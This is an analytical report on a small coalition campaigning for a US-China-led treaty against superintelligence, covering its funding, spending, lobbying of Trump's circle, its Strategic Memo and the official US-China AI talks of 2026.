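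The awards were most likely "speculation grants", which the fund makes quickly and outside its main process. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 individuals had budgets for such grants in February 2025, totalling roughly $20 million. The main results show a speculation grant next to an organisation's name if the organisation also won a recommendation in the full round. An applicant that received only a speculation grant could therefore be missing from the list.

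The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it. The first award came after the Survival and Flourishing Fund had published its 2024 results. Guerreschi reported the second in about June 2026, when the fund did not expect to announce that year's main recommendations until September. The fund could also have recorded the money under another name.

If these were speculation grants, they are weaker evidence of the fund's opinion of the coalition than the phrase "seeded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund" suggests. In its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the fund explains that individuals choose such grants, "instead of a committee that reflects the values of the fund at large". The coalition would have persuaded one or more of these individuals but not won a recommendation from the larger group of assessors.

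The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also connected to Jaan Tallinn, whom the coalition cites in support of its idea. Tallinn's donations paid for the fund's start in 2019, and Tallinn was the only funder of its main rounds in 2024 and 2025. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put those rounds at about $20 million and $35 million. In the forum appeal, Guerreschi lists Tallinn among those who "independently" raised the Baruch Plan and separately names the fund as the coalition's previous funder, without mentioning the link. Tallinn's reported remark dates from December 2023, before the coalition existed, so the grant cannot have influenced it. The grant also does not show that Tallinn personally supports the coalition. But the link is relevant to readers deciding whether to donate, because the coalition's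 main funder depends heavily on Tallinn's money.

The coalition's budget is small even though donors exist for this kind of campaign. In 2026 the fund listed $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for PauseAI Global, a member of the coalition. PauseAI Global thus received about 13 times as much in a single round as the coalition had reported in its whole history, even counting the $45,000.

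### Spending and current appeals

Guerreschi puts the coalition's spending at about $7,500 a month. In late 2026 this paid for a full-time executive director and a part-time chief operating officer, and the coalition had no office. The forum appeal earlier that year gave the same monthly figure but described the core team as "currently all-volunteer", and did not explain how the money was spent.

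The coalition also could not have spent $7,500 a month for the whole period unless it had other income. The 22 months from February 2025 to November 2026 would have cost $165,000, which is $50,000 more than all the awards together. Guerreschi mentions "recurrent and extended funding gaps", so spending probably fell well below that level for months at a time.

The coalition has kept asking for much more than it has raised. Around January 2026 it sought $150,000-400,000 by the end of the month to hire two or three people. By mid-year Guerreschi was considering either appealing for $500,000 to $1 million or finding an organisation to take over the team, because fundraising and administration took "far too much time". Since about October the coalition has sought $30,000 to cover 90 days and about $800,000 from institutions for the following 18 months. The larger sum would let it spend around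 $44,000 a month, nearly six times what it spends now.

In the comments on Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a proper US China led AI treaty* (2026), a reader who liked the idea and planned to help with the short-term funding worried that the group was "odd and not-well-connected", and so poorly suited to persuading powerful people. Guerreschi called this a fair concern but pointed to a wealthy upbringing in Italy, years spent in Miami's social circles, and contacts at the Vatican and the AI companies. Most of these connections were Guerreschi's own, so the coalition would struggle to replace them if Guerreschi left.

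## The campaign to persuade Trump, September 2025 to December 2026

By September 2025 the coalition had reversed its January position and wanted the United States and China to lead the treaty. Through its new campaign, The Deal of the Century, it tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty jointly with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi later called this a "major strategic pivot" away from broad engagement with states.

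### The argument, step by step

The coalition set out its reasoning in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, and Guerreschi repeated most of it in the forum appeal of early 2026. It has five steps:

1. No AI treaty can work unless both the United States and China join.
2. Xi is willing, since he has repeatedly called for global AI governance.
3. Trump is therefore the obstacle.
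4. A few people whom Trump trusts can change his mind.
5. Once Trump leads, Xi will follow, and the race to superintelligence will stop.

The need for both powers is hard to dispute, and the failed attempt to start with smaller states is evidence for it. Guerreschi adds that even a perfectly safe way of building AI would not help unless every leading developer had to use it.

Xi's willingness is much less certain, because a government can call for global governance without accepting any limit on itself. Gromyko also proposed an international ban in 1946, but rejected the inspections that would have made it enforceable. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views from around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic"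 and recommended narrow technical work instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Cai also opposed a closed club of a few technological powers, which is a difficulty for a treaty led by the United States and China. These experts do not speak for the Chinese government. However, according to an opinion piece in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV similarly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

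There is strong evidence that Trump is an obstacle. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anyone to "control and stifle" AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the Turkish for "globalist regulation". If the Turkish version is right, Trump was objecting to the kind of rules the coalition wants. He has also shown little attachment to international bodies. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *Of Course Trump Has No Room for Treaties* counts 66 that his administration left in January 2026. Even with Trump's support, a formal US treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and China would have to accept the terms.

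The people the coalition hopes will persuade Trump include Vice-President JD Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Pope Leo XIV, the podcaster Joe Rogan and the heads of several AI companies. According to the September post, three or four of them acting together would be enough. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Guerreschi said that two, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would be enough, because the coalition could then use its research to win over the others. He did not explain either number. Company heads have a reason to refuse, since the treaty would ban what some of them are trying to build, but also a reason to agree, since it would stop their rivals too.

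According to Guerreschi, Trump could be persuaded because he likes deals, has low approval ratings (35 to 40 per cent in early 2026) and wants a legacy. These are reasons for Trump to want some dramatic success, but an AI treaty is only one of many he could pursue.

The claim that Xi would follow has the least support, and the coalition's own historical model counts against it. In 1946 an American president led, and the Soviet Union refused. Xi's answer would depend on the terms, especially inspections and how far each country had to halt its AI industry.

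### How original the plan is

The September post said that no organisation was targeting Trump's inner circle on AI. By early 2026 Guerreschi had softened this, saying that "almost no one" was doing the political work for a treaty. Others had already made the same appeal to Trump in public. In April 2025, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that an AI deal with China could define his legacy. That July, *The AI Deal of the Century* (RealClearPolitics, 2025) urged him to make a deal preventing superintelligence, using almost the same slogan as the coalition.

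More such pieces followed in 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* called for a strong Trump-Xi agreement. Beall (2026), a former Pentagon AI strategist who heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted a narrower agreement covering only the use of AI for weapons and "runaway risk". The coalition's more distinctive contribution is its method of studying each influential person and approaching them privately, though outsiders cannot easily check whether others are doing the same.

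### What the treaty would have to do

The treaty's aims could conflict, since a body strong enough to prevent superintelligence and grave misuse could itself concentrate power. In the early 2026 appeal, Guerreschi accepts that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than risk a treaty that led to a worldwide dictatorship or permanently gave up AI's benefits.

The appeal does not say where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins, how much computing power developers could use, who would inspect them or how members would vote. It is also unclear whether the ban would be permanent. The September 2025 post would have allowed a superintelligence if there was strong evidence that it would be safe for humanity, conscious and happy. There is no accepted test for consciousness in AI, so this condition might amount to a permanent ban in practice.

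The coalition also makes promises that are hard to reconcile. It tells Trump that the treaty would secure American economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance, but Xi is supposed to lead the treaty as an equal partner. The coalition's draft programme for an event in Rome, *The ASI Race*, even includes the question of whether a deal could "contain China". Both governments would read the same text, so a clause that gave the United States a lasting lead would give Xi a reason not to sign. Such a clause would also do little to spread power and wealth more widely.

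### The odds

The September 2025 post estimated a 5-15 per cent chance that the campaign would influence Trump and, if it did, a 10-30 per cent chance that Trump would succeed. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.5 per cent, and multiplying the high ones gives 4.5 per cent. The post gives the combined chance as 1-3 per cent, which is centred on the product of the two midpoints (10 per cent of 20 per cent is 2 per cent) but leaves out both ends of the range.

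The 10-30 per cent figure has to account for five steps. Xi would have to agree, the two governments would have to settle a text, the United States would have to ratify it, most other countries would have to join, and the controls would have to work. If each step had a 60 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 8 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, each would need a chance of nearly 80 per cent.

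The post then multiplied the chance of success by the value of preventing extinction, which it treated as infinite, and concluded that the campaign was better than almost any alternative. This doesn't follow. Three per cent of an infinite value is infinite, but so is 0.1 per cent, so every plan with any chance of preventing extinction would come out equal, however weak or expensive. The post gave conventional advocacy a 0.1 per cent chance of success and valued it at "near zero", but said a few lines later that the coalition's own plan would still be better than nearly everything else with the same chance.

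Infinite values also make it impossible to evaluate plans that might backfire. If the campaign had a small chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship, and that outcome were infinitely bad, the calculation would subtract one infinity from another, which has no defined answer.

A large but finite value would allow a comparison. The post put the cost of its plan at $100,000-500,000 and that of conventional advocacy at $10-100 million. Even on the figures least favourable to the coalition, it would buy a 0.5 per cent chance for $500,000, or one percentage point per million dollars. Conventional advocacy would at best buy a 0.1 per cent chance for $10 million, or 0.01 of a percentage point per million, which would make the coalition 100 times better value.

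But that result depends entirely on the probabilities, and the post gave no evidence for its estimate of the campaign's chance of influencing Trump. If the real chance of success were one in 20,000, the campaign would lose its advantage in this comparison. The post rated conventional advocacy so low on the grounds that no UN treaty had ever constrained a superpower, but the coalition's own treaty would have to constrain two.

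Readers gave the post a score of −11 and left no comments, so their reasons for disliking it are unknown. According to the post, the opportunity would close after 2025 and the race might become unstoppable in about 12 months. The early 2026 appeal extended the opportunity to 2027.

### The Strategic Memo

The coalition's main product is the Strategic Memo, a guide to the people it wants to persuade. In September 2025 it was a 70-page analysis. Version 2.6, published on 30 December 2025, was about 350 pages long. Version 2.9 followed in August 2026. Version 3.0, first due in January 2026, was still a draft in December 2026.

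The memo describes each person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests how to approach that person. Guerreschi says more than 170 pages are psychological profiles. The enforcement measures meant to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarian rule take up 13 pages. This balance is reasonable for a lobbying guide, but it leaves much of the treaty's hardest problem to be worked out later.

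In the appeal, the coalition reports that most of the people profiled share humanist values and are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race. It based this conclusion on published articles and videos. Several of the people profiled have warned openly about AI, but public statements are weak evidence of private feelings.

### The tour of October 2025

In October 2025 the coalition toured the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. It reported making more than 85 contacts, compared with the 15 to 20 it had expected, and spending about $180 per "high-value meeting". Guerreschi says the team met policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including senior advisers to two of the people it wanted to reach, and handed over letters at all three companies' offices.

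The coalition's figures for the memo and the tour vary between its own texts:

| Item | Figures the coalition has given |
|---|---|
| Length of the memo around version 2.6 | 350, 354, 356 and more than 370 pages |
| Sources behind the memo | More than 517; more than 667; more than 667 for each person |
| Total from the tour | More than 85 "contacts"; more than 85 "meetings" |
| AI company staff | 23 officials; more than 26 meetings |
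| National security contacts | 18 engagements; 8 contacts plus 4 intelligence officials |
| People the campaign wants to persuade | 10, 12, more than 14, more than 15 |

Three of the page counts (350, 356 and more than 370) come from one post, the early 2026 appeal, and the fourth comes from Guerreschi's forum profile. Most of the differences are small, and some may come from counting different things. The difference between a contact and a meeting matters more, because a contact could be a short conversation at an event. In Guerreschi's fullest account on Manifund, the company officials and national security engagements add up to 41, and he does not identify most of the other 44 or so.

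None of these contacts was a commitment. Guerreschi says the tour produced people who might arrange introductions to two of ten main targets ("direct introducer pathways"). The coalition then planned a second tour to get three or four influential people to commit to a joint private pitch to Trump by April 2026. It also hoped for five to eight substantive meetings that year with the influential people themselves. In later updates, Guerreschi reported no second tour, no commitments and no such meetings.

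### Letters and events in 2026

On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began, the coalition published an open letter urging him to strike the deal. Guerreschi says it also "routed" the letter to Trump, but reports no reply. Around the same time, the coalition published an analysis of how the Vatican and Anthropic might work together, after the Pope presented an encyclical on AI alongside an Anthropic co-founder.

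The Rome event was planned as a half-day symposium at Palazzo Falletti on the Vatican's possible role in an AI treaty. The coalition's draft programme, last changed on 11 March, gave 18 June as a tentative date and had no confirmed partner. It also scheduled the follow-up sessions for 4 and 5 June, two weeks before the symposium. Guerreschi's progress updates from about June and October don't mention the symposium, so it probably did not take place. The symposium is easy to confuse with a conference of Nobel laureates at the Vatican on 14-16 July. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that this conference called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

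The coalition held a roundtable in Washington in September. It had wanted a local co-host and a format that would attract officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. Guerreschi reports that the event took place but doesn't say who attended. Afterwards the coalition replaced the roundtables with private "Consultations on a Bold and Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty".

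By about October, Guerreschi was claiming "working channels" to four of twelve power brokers, compared with possible introductions to two people a year earlier. He does not name the four or define a working channel, which could mean anything from regular talks with a power broker to email replies from an assistant. This kind of lobbying may require confidentiality, but without these details donors cannot verify the progress he claims.

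### The objections on LessWrong

The campaign seems to have had no independent press coverage, and most of the outside criticism comes from readers of online forums. When Guerreschi posted the early 2026 appeal on LessWrong, one commenter argued that Trump would reject this treaty because he had a record of rejecting treaties and cooperation. The commenter also said that people committed to faster AI development were paying for Trump's AI policy and that the coalition could never match OpenAI's money, and suggested helping to remove Trump from office instead.

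Guerreschi answered that removal was very unlikely and that Vance, who would take over, might be easier to persuade because of his connection with the Pope. Guerreschi also said that Trump responds to incentives other than money, and linked to a list of 22 reasons he could be persuaded. The commenter complained that the list often presented evidence against the plan as evidence for it. One reason on the list was that Trump's low approval ratings meant he needed a great achievement. The commenter compared this to expecting a gambler to start betting wisely because he was deep in debt. Guerreschi replied that low ratings would make Trump more open to trusted people with a good plan, even if he acted out of vanity.

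The commenter is right that needing a success does not make someone likely to choose a particular one. In his reply about incentives, Guerreschi did not explain why they would outweigh the wishes of wealthy donors. But the commenter offered no evidence that donors control Trump's AI policy, and Trump's record does not rule out all cooperation, since he later agreed to AI talks with China that year.

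Another reader worried that the team lacked the right connections. Guerreschi cited the October tour as proof of access and said the coalition was short of staff, not introductions. The tour does show that a small group could get appointments with company employees, but it is weaker evidence that the group could persuade the companies, let alone Trump.

### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

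While the coalition was trying to reach Trump's circle, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks for two years. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Trump was vaguer when journalists asked whether the risks under discussion were biological, nuclear or cyber. He nodded and said, "Could be, yeah", according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026).

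There is no evidence that the coalition influenced this agreement, and its letter came out only a day before the visit began. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) trace the revival of the talks to an announcement by Anthropic on 7 April. The company said its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly.

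Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

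The U.S. and Chinese governments had not opened talks on banning superintelligence, though the dialogue's name could suggest otherwise to anyone following the coalition's campaign. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not for systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version of the agreement, which uses the term "AI".

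On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to keep competing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

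Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech against regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip sales to China just before the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This falls far short of a treaty with inspections, but it goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

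### Modest exchange or a binding treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest, with government experts from both countries meeting regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing specific risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. Agreed limits might come later, once the governments trust each other more, but MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and where the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

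This approach suits dangers that each country would want to reduce whatever the other did, such as terrorists getting help with a biological weapon. It is less suited to the danger that most concerns the coalition. If each government believes that stopping would hand superintelligence to its rival, sharing test methods will not make either of them stop. They would need a mutual commitment and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

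The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. MacCarthy and Schonander would build trust gradually, while the coalition believes superintelligence could arrive before that process produced any limits. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, took a position between them. It said nobody should expect a treaty from the meeting, but that the two governments should use it to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI.
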